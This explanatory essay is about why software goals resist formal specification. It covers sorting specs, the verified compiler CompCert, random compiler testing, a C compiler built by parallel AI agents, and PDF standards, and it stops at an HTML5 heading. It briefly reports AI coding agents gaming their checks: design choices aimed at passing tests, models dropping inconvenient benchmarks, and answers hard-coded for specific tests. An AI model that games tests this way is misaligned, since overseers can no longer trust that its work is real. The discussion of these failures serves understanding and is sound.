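# Why most software goals resist formal specification, and what this means for generating programs from stated goals

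## What a formal specification is, and how programs are generated from one

A formal specification is a statement of what a program must do, in a mathematical language precise enough for a machine to check. In formal verification, a person or a tool writes the program, and a machine checks a proof that the program meets its specification. In program synthesis, a tool constructs the program from the specification. Any guarantee covers only what the specification states. People have managed to specify most of what matters for a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, but nobody has done this for a web browser, and some engineers argue that it can't be done.

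This matters more now that language models write whole programs from a few sentences of English. A request like "build a web browser better than its competitors" is a declarative goal, which describes the wanted result but not how to reach it. A coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input) will produce something in response, but it may not be what the person meant. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that turning such requests into checkable specifications is now the key challenge for reliable software.

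### Specification, implementation, proof and oracle

The specification is what a system should do, the implementation is what it does, and verification determines whether the two agree, according to *Generative AI for Specifications* by Galois, a contract research company that specialises in software reliability.

Lahiri describes verification methods of different strengths. Tests compare a program with its specification on finitely many inputs. Runtime checks are conditions the program evaluates while it runs, so they cover every execution but catch an error only when it occurs. A proof covers all possible inputs. Proofs about programs are long and easy to get wrong, so people check them with a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) that verifies every step.

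A specification can be partial, covering only some of a program's behaviour. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Galois principal scientist Mike Dodds, gives the example of the borrow checker in the programming language Rust. It enforces a very useful one-line specification, that the program will not cause memory errors, and leaves the rest of the program's behaviour unconstrained.

An oracle is anything that can settle whether a program's output is right, such as a test, a trusted older program, or a human judge. A specification can be the oracle for an implementation, but the specification's only oracle, as Lahiri points out, is the person who wanted the program, and that person may never have put the wish into words. Jackson (2018), in *a new way to think about specifications*, therefore places the need above the specification and asks whether a correct system is necessarily safe.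 The example is an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The need was to keep a braking system off exactly when the aircraft was in the air. The specification kept it off exactly when the wheels sent no pulses, meaning they were not turning. Wheels that skid along a wet runway do not turn either, so software could follow the specification perfectly and still keep the braking system off on the ground.

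### Sorting the list [3, 1, 2]

A program that sorts lists of numbers should return [1, 2, 3] when given [3, 1, 2]. A natural first specification is that the output is in ascending order. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, makes this precise in Rocq with three rules. The empty list is sorted. Any list of one element is sorted. A longer list is sorted if its first element is no larger than its second and the list from the second element onwards is sorted.

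Under these rules, [1, 2, 3] passes, and so do [1, 1, 1], [40] and the empty list. A program that returns the empty list for every input therefore meets the specification, and the proof is trivial.

GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and favouring the variants that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a buggy sorting program, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which scored perfectly because an empty list contains nothing out of order. This is called underspecification, which means that the stated goal admits programs that the person who stated it would reject.

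The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with the same numbers, each as often as before. The textbook's full definition of a correct sorting function f joins the two conditions:

∀ al, Permutation al (f al) ∧ sorted (f al)

In words, for every list al, the output f(al) must be a sorted permutation (rearrangement) of al. The list [3, 1, 2] has six rearrangements, and only [1, 2, 3] is in ascending order, so the specification now allows only the correct output. Both conditions are necessary. If the output only had to be a rearrangement of the input, a program could return [3, 1, 2] unchanged.

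The textbook's program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into a sorted list. Given 2, 1 and 3, it makes [2], then puts 1 in front to get [1, 2], then moves past both to put 3 at the end. The proof has the same structure as the program. It shows that a single insertion keeps a sorted list sorted and adds only the new number, then uses induction to extend this to lists of any length.

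Careful readers can miss that an empty list satisfies a specification. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", even though the empty list satisfies it. The fix was to require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

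Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) looked for such defects systematically in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*. They call a specification too strong if it rejects an intended output and too weak if it accepts an unintended one. To find weak specifications, they took a test input with its right answer, changed the answer slightly or replaced it with a random one, and checked whether the specification accepted the new answer. They found 34 problems across 350 reference specifications in two published benchmarks, 28 of which were underspecified output conditions.

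*Insertion Sort*, a 2020 Princeton University edition of the same textbook chapter, warns that one can prove that a program satisfies its specification but not that the specification is the right one. To address this, the chapter defines "sorted" in two different ways and proves the definitions equivalent. This raises confidence, but it would not have exposed the missing rearrangement condition, because both definitions accept the empty list.

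Even the full specification leaves some things open, such as the order of equal items. Two 3s in a list of numbers are interchangeable, but two records usually are not. If a program sorts customers by age, and Ann and Cy are both 30 while Bo is 25, then (Bo, Ann, Cy) and (Bo, Cy, Ann) are both ascending rearrangements. Programmers call a sort stable if it always keeps equal items in their original order. The C language's standard sorting function, qsort, is not guaranteed to be stable, as null program's *Stabilizing C's Quicksort* (2014) explains, although the version in the GNU C library, standard on most Linux systems, was in practice a stable merge sort.

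In October 2023 a developer of that library removed the merge sort because it needed extra memory, and requesting that memory could cause delays of unpredictable length. Zanella (2023), in a change note headed *stdlib*, preferred a method that runs in a small, constant amount of memory, even though it would be slower. The merge sort was back within three months, although it needed extra memory in proportion to the length of the list. Zanella (2024), in a second *stdlib* note, wrote that neither the C standard nor POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires stability, but that multiple programs had come to expect it. Both versions of qsort met the written specification, but these programs depended on a property it didn't include.

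The specification also leaves speed open. A program could try the rearrangements of its input one by one, stop at the first in ascending order, and still be provably correct. For [3, 1, 2], that takes at most six attempts. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion rearrangements, so a machine that checked a billion per second could take 77 years. The Software Foundations chapter works out how much time and space an insertion takes, but states that it will not prove these results.

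A specification can also limit the resources a program uses, but programs can meet these limits in unintended ways too. In another GenProg experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, the scoring capped the processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time. A set of lecture slides, also titled *Intent Formalization*, gives the infinite loop as a typical way around an incomplete specification, because "whatever the program returns is sorted" is trivially true of a program that never returns. Rocq rules out infinite loops because it accepts only functions that return a result for every input.

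### How tools generate a program from a goal

According to Solar-Lezama's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), a compiler applies transformation rules on a schedule fixed in advance, while a synthesizer searches among possible programs to discover how to perform the task. Synthesis methods differ in what they accept as the goal. *Program synthesis*, a Cambridge lecture (Yallop, 2023), shows that one small goal can be expressed as a formula, a type, an existing program, examples or a phrase of English.

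| Method | "The larger of x and y" as its input | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | f(x, y) ≥ x, and f(x, y) ≥ y, and f(x, y) is x or y | The formula holds for all inputs, with a proof |
| Syntax-guided search | The same formula, plus a grammar of permitted expressions | The formula holds for all inputs, after an automatic check |
| Input-output examples | f(2, 4) = 4, f(5, 2) = 5 | The right answer on those inputs |
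| Test suite | Code that runs f and checks the results | A pass on those tests |
| Prose request to a language model | "The larger of x and y" | Nothing, until somebody adds a check |

Deductive synthesis generates a program by proving that for every input there exists an output that satisfies the specification. If the proof is constructive, it contains a method for computing that output. *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq* (Frade, 2025) sets sorting as an exercise in this approach. The student proves that every list of integers has a sorted rearrangement. For the empty list, this is the empty list itself. For any other list, the student takes the sorted version of everything after the first element and inserts the first element where it belongs. The finished proof both defines a sorting function and shows that the function is correct.

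Someone has to find the proof, and for decades this limited the approach to small programs and to people with the patience for it. Language models now do much of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested off-the-shelf models by giving them formal specifications and asking for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. These figures are from September 2025 and are surely too low for current models. Adding an English description made no significant difference, which suggests that the models could get what they needed from the formal specification.

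*Search-based Program Synthesis* by Alur and colleagues (2018) describes syntax-guided search, in which a grammar sets the rules for which expressions the tool may try. If the grammar permits only sums of x, y and constants, no expression it allows will always return the larger of x and y. If it also permits "if … then … else", a solution exists, and the tool finds it by alternating between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes an expression that works on the inputs collected so far, and the verifier looks for an input on which the expression fails, which is added to the collection for the next round.

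In a typical run, the learner first proposes x. The verifier returns the counterexample x = 0, y = 1, where x is the smaller number. The learner then proposes y, and the verifier returns x = 1, y = 0. A further round adds x = 0, y = 0. The learner next proposes x + y, which is right on all three inputs, but the verifier returns x = 1, y = 1, where the sum is 2 instead of 1. The learner then proposes "if x ≤ y then y, else x", which has no counterexample.

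The verifier checks a program only against the formula, so a wrong program can pass if the formula omits a requirement. Yallop's slide gives just the first two conditions, that f(x, y) is at least x and at least y. A program that returns the larger number plus one satisfies both, and so does one that returns |x| + |y|. Requiring the answer to be one of the two inputs rules out such programs, just as the rearrangement condition in sorting rules out ordered lists that don't contain the original items.

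Many people who could never write such a formula can give examples, and Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill generates programs from these. In the case that Alur and colleagues discuss, the user shows that "Nancy FreeHafer" should become "FreeHafer, N.", and the tool finds a program that outputs everything after the first space, then a comma, then the first letter and a full stop. This program fits the example, but the example doesn't show how to handle middle names. Given "Nancy Ann FreeHafer", the program would return "Ann FreeHafer, N.", which may or may not be what the user wants.

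Tests have the same limit, though a test can check a property of the output without stating the output, as the Lincoln Labs tests did. Hillel Wayne, in his newsletter Computer Things, accepts a test as a specification if it expresses a requirement, such as that Max([1, 3, 2]) must return 3. A function that returns 3 for every list also meets that requirement.

A prose request is the easiest way to state a goal, but it specifies the least about the program. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurred twice. A language model will typically return a program for one reading without mentioning the other. One remedy is to generate several candidate programs, find an input for which their outputs differ, and ask the user which output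 is right. Lahiri reports a study of one such tool, TiCoder, in which 15 professional developers' rate of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The method works when users can recognise the right output at a glance, which is much easier for short lists than for large systems.

Any of these methods may produce several programs that fit the stated goal. Solar-Lezama notes that choosing well among them can determine whether the tool is useful at all, although a tool builder could tell users they have no right to complain about any program that fits the goal they stated.

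### What "no specification" can mean

People say of many systems that they have no specification, and they can mean quite different things by it.

A goal may lack a formal specification because nobody has written one. For example, the C standard does not require sorting to be stable, though the requirement can be stated precisely: if two items compare as equal, the one that came first in the input comes first in the output. Such gaps can be closed by writing the missing specification.

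Sometimes the people concerned have not decided what they want, or do not agree. Dodds (2024), who has done proof work on parsers, cryptography and protocols at Galois, describes this problem in *Proofs in the Wild*. Clients asked for a specification may offer a two-slide presentation, 7,000 pages of semi-structured prose, or both. When told that the system departs from the document, they reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. When asked whether the specification should allow some particular behaviour, they say they have never thought about it. Writing more formulas does not help until somebody makes that decision.

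The last possibility is that no precise statement would capture what people want. Dodds holds that this is normal outside a few domains, and explicitly distinguishes it from cases where specifications are missing because "no-one wrote them yet". The claim is hard to establish, because we would expect decades without a specification under any of the three explanations, and much of the essay's evidence concerns people who had not decided or did not agree.

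Some goals that look impossible to state can also be partly recovered. Network engineers want high throughput and low delay but often cannot say how much of one they would trade for the other. The *Intent Formalization* slides describe a tool that repeatedly shows an engineer two network designs and asks which is better. After n answers, the median result is at least as good as a fraction 2^(−1/(n+1)) of all possible designs, or about 92% for seven answers. However, the theorem assumes that the engineer's preferences already follow some fixed function, written or not, that the questions can uncover.

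### Dodds's five marks of a useful specification

As a rule of thumb, the Galois essay lists five characteristics that the most useful formal specifications often share:

- They are mathematically clean, in that a fairly simple collection of mathematical notions suffices to write them.
- They are easy to reason about, so that a person or a tool can study the specification in place of the system.
- They have a clear boundary between the inside of the system and the outside, and describe what happens at that boundary.
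- Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them.
- They are stable under change: when the system evolves, the specification changes little.

Sorting does well on all of these. Two short conditions define it, concern only the input and output, and hold for every sorting method. Sorting is weakest on agreement. In the qsort episode, programs that called the function relied on something other than what the standard specified.

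Dodds based the list on systems that people have already specified and verified, so a system that lacks one of the listed features may be harder to specify but not impossible. The remedy also depends on which feature is missing, since better mathematics can simplify an ugly definition but cannot make users agree.

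## A C compiler: a program whose main goal can be written down

Compilers, which turn source code into machine code, are "complicated programs with a simple specification", as Leroy put it in *Verifying a compiler* (2011). If compilation succeeds, the machine code should behave the way the source program is defined to behave.

The specification is simple because the compiler's author doesn't need to know what the programs being compiled are for. The source program already specifies, in a precise language, what the machine code must do. If a payroll program pays everyone twice, the machine code produced by a correct compiler does the same.

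### The correctness condition

CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C that comes with a machine-checked proof. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the proof shows that whenever the compiler produces code from a source program without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour is one of the source program's possible observable behaviours. Observable behaviour means the program's input and output, whether it ever stops, and whether it stops normally or with an error. It doesn't include running time or memory use.

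The words "one of" are there because C leaves some choices open. For example, C does not specify which function runs first in the expression f() + g(). If f prints "a" and g prints "b", a correct compiler can produce a program that prints either "ab" or "ba".

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, writes the condition as a formula:

S safe ⟹ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

C ⇓ B means that C can run with behaviour B, and "safe" means that S never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. So if S is safe, everything the machine code can do is something the source program could have done. Requiring identical behaviours would be too strict. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a compiler that deletes the division removes a possible crash, and few people would call that a bug.

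Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program also satisfies this condition. Such a compiler is like the sorting program that always returns an empty list. Leroy relies on ordinary testing to rule it out, which is reasonable because a user would notice the problem within seconds.

The formula is short because it relies on other definitions, and writing those is the hard part. They have to specify formally what every C program and every machine instruction does. In the version of CompCert that Leroy describes, the definition of the source language took 1,100 lines. The whole development was 42,000 lines, 76% of them proof, and took about three person-years.

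The official C standard is written in English, so no proof can establish that a formal definition of C matches it. Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, gave this as a reason not to rely on CompCert. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reports that he could not be certain CompCert and the seL4 proofs make the same assumptions about the meaning of C.

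CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each with its own proof, and these combine into a proof of the whole translation. For some passes, the developers proved only a checker correct. One example is register allocation, which assigns values to the processor's few fast storage slots. A good assignment is hard to find, but it is easy to check that values needed at the same time don't share a slot. Unproved code produces an assignment, the proved checker tests it, and compilation stops if the check fails.

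### What random testing found

Most C compilers have no such proof, and in 2011 their developers relied mainly on fixed test suites. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. A test harness compiles each program with several compilers and runs the results. Each run ends by printing a number computed from the program's variables, and the harness compares these numbers. If one compiler's number differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

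This method works without anyone knowing the right answer in advance, but only if each program has exactly one. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which anything may happen, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may pick from a set of options. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding both.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

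Csmith also found bugs in CompCert. Six produced wrong code, and all six were in parts of the front end that had no proof at the time. One of them reversed the result of comparing −1 with a value of 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an invalid instruction without contradicting its proof, although the assembler rejected it.

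Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle of every other compiler they tested, where the optimisations are, but none in that part of CompCert after about six years of processor time. This result alone would be weaker evidence than it sounds. Csmith, the random program generator they used, also eventually seemed to stop finding new bugs in GCC and LLVM, but other techniques then found many more (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020). A random generator has biases and can't reach some parts of a compiler. The reason to trust CompCert's optimiser is therefore the proof, and the tests help check that the proof is about the right thing.

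Later faults fit the same pattern. Monniaux and Boulmé examined where CompCert could still go wrong, and the errors they list are in specifications and unproved code. One version printed the operands of a rare instruction in the wrong order. In another case, the specification of certain operations omitted some of the registers they overwrite. This seems to have caused no wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But a developer could have added a standard optimisation, proved the whole compiler correct again, and still had a compiler that generated wrong code.

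The theorem doesn't cover speed either, which Leroy's team measured separately. On a small set of benchmarks, CompCert's compiled code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, and 12% slower than code compiled at GCC's second optimisation level.

CompCert's proof of correctness does not rule out slow code, as a recent case from the nuclear industry shows. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how the reactor company Framatome uses CompCert for systems that shut reactors down safely. Engineers draw diagrams, a generator turns these into C, an independent tool checks the C against the diagrams, and CompCert compiles it. The generated C contains long runs of instructions that copy small blocks of data. CompCert compiled these correctly but inefficiently, because it treats each copy as a single unit that its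 optimisations cannot change. Berard and Kreckel found the problem by inspecting the output, then changed the compiler to merge neighbouring copies and copy more bytes at a time.

The code that expanded these copies into machine instructions had not been proved correct, and Monniaux and Boulmé report that an earlier bug in it had produced wrong code on four types of processor. Berard and Kreckel replaced it with a proved version, so their work on speed also removed code that users had to trust without proof.

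### A compiler written by 16 agents

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes an experiment in which coding agents wrote a C compiler without proving it correct. The stated goal was an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that was compatible with GCC and could compile the Linux kernel. Sixteen agents running the model Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for two weeks, without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

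The compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three types of processor, with some help from GCC on one of them. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite.

Carlini ran each agent in an endless loop. Whenever an agent finished a task, a new session began and the agent picked its next task, usually the one that seemed most obvious. No human reviewed the work between sessions, so the tests determined what the agents worked towards. This is why Carlini writes that the task verifier must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests and the feedback they gave. When new features kept breaking old ones late in the project, for example, Carlini added automatic checks to prevent it. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's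 *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* objected that a human was constantly redesigning the tests.

The Linux kernel needed a different kind of test. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures that agents can divide among themselves, but a kernel either works or doesn't, so all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini used GCC as an oracle. The test harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler were fine. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files. The method requires an existing trusted compiler for the same language, and C has several.

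The tests helped much less with the rest of the goal. Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler and had assigned one agent to make its output efficient. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with all of its optimisations off. Carlini judged the compiler's own Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

The failure on the boot code is more surprising. A PC starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the compiler could generate correct code for it, but that code was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The agents' compiler therefore uses GCC for this step. The 16-bit code met the correctness condition because the condition doesn't limit size.

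Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, read the compiler's source code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation, of the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He found nothing new in the design and thought Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. If so, the agents drew on existing compilers as well as a short prompt and a test suite, and the experiment is weaker evidence about programs that nobody has written before. Lattner also found that some design choices were aimed at passing tests rather than at general abstractions, and concluded that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

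John Regehr, whose research group built Csmith, tested this more directly. Regehr (2026) began from another user's results, in which the compiler had produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and failed on 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, a newer generator that can predict the right output itself. In the 2011 study, every version of GCC failed on fewer than one in 2,000 Csmith programs.

Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines of code and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each generator turned up no further failures. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was too specialised to its original tests to be repaired, but he was wrong. Lattner's prediction looks too pessimistic for the part of C that these generators cover, though Regehr expects more bugs of the same kind in the rest of the language.

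Most of the bugs were mistakes that come from implementing C without reading the standard closely. For instance, C requires arithmetic on unsigned numbers to wrap around, so −8 as a 32-bit unsigned number is 4,294,967,288. The compiler could treat it as −8 instead. The standard defines the correct result, but a compiler can pass 99% of a test suite that doesn't include this case.

### Regehr's executable oracles

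A few weeks later, in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), Regehr concluded more generally that we can't trust a coding agent to do any part of a job well if it is free to do that part badly. He proposes removing that freedom with executable oracles, which are tools that automatically check some aspect of the program. Csmith is a much stronger oracle than a single test, which is weak, because it replaces a vast collection of tests. Regehr argues that the compiler would not have had its miscompilation bugs (34 by this later count) if Carlini's loop had included Csmith and YARPGen.

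To measure speed, Regehr suggests counting the instructions that the compiled programs execute and comparing the count with that for GCC's unoptimised output. Regehr expects Claude would have done significantly better with this feedback, but calls this speculation.

A smaller trial also supports the idea. Compilers include analyses that work out which bits of a value must be 0, or must be 1, every time the program runs. Such an analysis has to be sound, meaning it never claims a bit is fixed when it isn't, and it should be precise, meaning it finds as many fixed bits as possible. Either requirement alone is easy to satisfy trivially, because an analysis that claims nothing is sound, and one that ignores the truth can look very precise. Requiring both rules out these trivial solutions, just as requiring a sorted list to be a rearrangement of the input does for sorting. Regehr gave Codex a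 tool to check each property, and the results were better than anything Regehr had seen in a real compiler or in the group's earlier work. Nothing limited code size, and Codex wrote some very large functions.

Regehr includes formal verifiers among the possible oracles, so a team of agents could in principle try to prove a theorem like CompCert's instead of trying to pass a test suite. But Regehr knows of no good oracle for some qualities, including a sound architecture, the absence of needless complexity, and a polished user interface. Security has partial oracles, such as random testing, which may miss the misuse of a cryptographic library. Regehr has also seen models drop inconvenient benchmarks and write the answers to specific tests into a program, so someone still has to watch the agent and inspect its work.

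### Verified compilers as a test of safe self-improvement

Many compilers can compile their own source code. This makes verified compilers a candidate for a first, low-risk test of self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successors. The worry is that a small flaw in an early version could grow as later versions become more capable, perhaps too fast for people to react.

Compilers have a well-known version of this problem. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler modified to insert a back door whenever it compiles a certain program, and to insert the same modification whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, and all later versions will still insert the back door.

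A correctness proof addresses this directly, because a compiler is itself a program and the theorem applies when it compiles its own source code. If the first version is correct, the version it compiles from that source behaves the same way, so it is correct too, and by induction so is every later version. CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, compiles itself. CompCert can't, because it compiles C and its developers wrote most of it in Rocq's language.

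Simply recompiling the same source soon stops helping, since each new version makes the same decisions as the last. The proposed compiler therefore searches through huge numbers of alternative programs in parallel, as engineers do when they tune the software that runs AI models. A faster compiler could then search further in the same time and find a better version of itself. The problem is also a practical choice because the correctness condition is already formal, researchers have decades of experience with such proofs, and faster compilers save money on computing. An experiment that goes wrong is also unlikely to hurt anyone.

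The induction, though, preserves only the properties that the theorem states. A compiler must be free to choose among many correct outputs so that it can find better ones, but it could misuse this freedom. A compiler that serves many companies could order the instructions in one company's program in a way that reveals another company's source code, and every output would still be correct. Its response time could also leak secrets. One remedy is to define a set of compilers that always give the same output for the same input and whose choices never depend on other people's secrets, and let the search pick from that set. But somebody has to anticipate the danger before they can define the set.

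### Undefined behaviour and error messages

The correctness condition covers only safe source programs, and many real programs are not safe. In C, for example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined. Yang and colleagues found that several compilers treated "x + 1 is greater than x" as always true, although the same compilers computed the largest integer plus 1 as the most negative one. They also cite a case in Google's Native Client, software for running untrusted code safely, in which a routine cleanup of the source introduced an undefined operation. The compiler then turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing, which the language permits when an operation is undefined.

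Compiler developers can define some of the behavior that the standard leaves undefined. CompCert, for example, defines the result of signed overflow, but its correctness theorem does not cover programs that read past the end of an array.

The correctness condition doesn't cover error messages. In Leroy's formal definition, the outcome for a rejected program is the single value Error, so a compiler that gave no explanation would be just as correct as one that explained the problem. Helpfulness is also harder to measure than, say, compilation time, because it depends on what the programmer meant to write. If someone forgets a closing brace on line 10, a compiler may not detect the problem until the end of the file, hundreds of lines later, but a helpful message would point to line 10.

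## PDF and HTML: file formats whose standards do not match their use

PDF viewers try to make sense of faulty files, because someone who opens one usually got it from somebody else and can't fix it. A compiler can reject a faulty program because the person running the compiler can usually fix the source code. The PDF standard hardly covers how viewers should interpret faulty files.

Adobe published the first version of PDF in 1993. The format has been an international standard, ISO 32000, since 2008, and the current version is about 1,000 pages long. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* counts about 60 PDF viewers across the platforms in active use. Dodds, whose company spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, wrote in that essay that a precise and coherent specification "seems impossible today", even though the format has a maintained standard and many implementations.

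### Why every PDF reader repairs files

A PDF file is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts and images. Its cross-reference table records where each object starts, in bytes from the beginning of the file. A PDF reader can use this table to jump straight to page 100 without looking at the first 99.

The table is easy to break. Suppose an image starts at byte 5,000, after 200 line breaks. If a text editor saves the file with two-byte line breaks instead of one-byte ones, the image moves to byte 5,200, but the table still lists 5,000. In SE Radio's *Episode 532 Peter Wyatt and Duff Johnson on 30 years of PDF* (2022), Wyatt, who co-leads work on the standard, tells anyone who isn't a PDF specialist not to edit the files by hand.

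A program that finds no image at byte 5,000 can stop, or it can look for the image some other way. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) compared several parsers, the parts of programs that work out the structure of their input. Those written in Python mostly relied on the table alone and couldn't retrieve objects when it was wrong. Poir, which didn't depend on the table, tolerated the most faults. According to its source code, another parser, *omniparse 0.4.1*, first tries to read the file strictly, then falls back on other methods so that truncated downloads and files with corrupt tables still produce useful output.

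Dodds explains that when a file doesn't open, the user is likely to blame the PDF reader rather than the program that made the file. A reader that enforced the standard would lose users to one that didn't, so every reader repairs faulty files. The standard gives little guidance on the repairs because, as Wyatt says, it specifies the file format and places very few requirements on software. Developers therefore invent their own repairs, so two readers can turn the same faulty file into different documents.

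The repairs also make new faults more likely. A developer whose program writes slightly wrong PDFs may never find out, because the files still open. Wyatt describes a typo in one program that ended up in a couple of hundred million files. Every PDF reader then has to handle the mistake for as long as people keep the files, which for archives can mean 50 or 100 years.

### Files that experts can't classify

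Dodds reports that in a large collection of PDFs, some clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but for the majority "all that we can do is shrug". The essay gives no count, and the project's test data can't provide one, because experts picked the files by hand so that the right answer was known. *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (2022) describes a set of 100,001 good and 100,001 bad files. The "good" files included faulty ones if there was only one sensible way to correct them.

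Existing parsers don't settle whether a file is valid either. *Topological Differential Testing* (2020) used 120 files, most of them designed to break some rule of the format. The program mutool accepted some that the other parsers rejected, and the results seemed to depend on exactly where a file ended. *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers* (2020) therefore proposes judging a file by the pattern of error messages from many parsers at once. This method needs no formal specification, but it needs samples of good and bad files, so somebody still has to decide what counts as good.

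A file can follow the standard and still be unsafe. A malicious PDF may contain harmful JavaScript or a phishing form without having any syntax errors (Anantharaman, 2023).

### An image with two widths

Some of the disagreement comes from gaps in the standard. PDF allows small images to be placed directly in a page's content, each with a list of named properties. Property names can be abbreviated for these images only, so the width can appear as "Width" or "W". The standard bans repeated names, but "Width" and "W" are different names. Until recently, it did not specify what a PDF reader should do if a file gave a Width of 100 and a W of 200.

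Galois and the PDF Association, the industry body that coordinates work on the standard, made a file of eight images to test how viewers handled the ambiguity, which dated from 1993. Two images were ordinary, and the other six had a correct value under a property's abbreviated name and a wrong or different value under its full name. A viewer that always preferred the abbreviation would show eight identical images. Six prominent viewers gave conflicting results, and some were inconsistent from one property to the next.

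The standard could reasonably have banned such files, or required readers to use the last value, the first, or always the full name. The association's technical group decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. Galois explains that the best choice is usually one that matches much of the existing software and is simple enough for everyone else to adopt. Any of these rules would have been easy to write formally, but the group first had to choose one.

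### What Galois built

Galois did this work for SafeDocs, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA's *SafeDocs* describes a plan to extract the syntax that people actually use, including faulty syntax that readers deliberately accept, and then find a simpler, unambiguous subset of it. Programmers would get tools to build verified parsers for the subset and to translate existing files into it.

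Galois's Format Analysis Workbench runs a large collection of files through many parsers and groups the files by the results. Dodds (2024), in *Parsing and Understanding in a Messy World*, compares this to detective work, because conflicting implementations have given real formats many dialects.

The other main tool is DaeDaLus, a language for describing file formats. An engineer writes a description, and a compiler generates a parser from it, for example in C++. This is program synthesis in a narrow domain. Standard grammars for programming languages can't describe PDF, because the meaning of one part of a file can determine the structure of a later part, such as when a number gives the count of the items that follow. DaeDaLus can express this dependency, and a finished description determines whether any given sequence of bytes belongs to the format.

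Writing the description also exposed the problem with inline images. The engineers found it annoying to write the same rule twice, once for "BitsPerComponent" and once for "BPC", and wanted to merge the two, so they asked the PDF Association about the abbreviations. Galois' *Building DaeDaLus and ICARUS* reports that after about a year, the team had found seven new issues in the standard.

By 2024 the team had described 20 formats. Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues report in *Daedalus* that their PDF parser was the only one to come out free of defects in a red-teaming exercise (a test in which people try to break the software). But a parser can be free of defects and still interpret a faulty file in a way that nobody else has agreed to. Dodds judged the formal description behind the PDF work to be neither descriptive nor normative, because it differs from what real PDF readers do and doesn't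 capture what Galois thinks they should do. Some difference from real readers was unavoidable, since a description that gives one answer can match at most one of two readers that disagree.

The PDF Association had more success with a smaller target. The Arlington PDF Model is a set of tables listing the properties each kind of PDF object may have and the type of value each property takes. Wyatt (2021), in *Arlington PDF model*, describes checks against real files that found misspelt and wrongly capitalised names. The PDF Association's *SafeDocs’ latest research into securing PDF* attributes several changes in PDF 2.0 to the model, some of which brought the standard into line with existing practice. The model covers the parts of a correct file but does not specify how to repair a broken one.

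### HTML5: a defined result for every input

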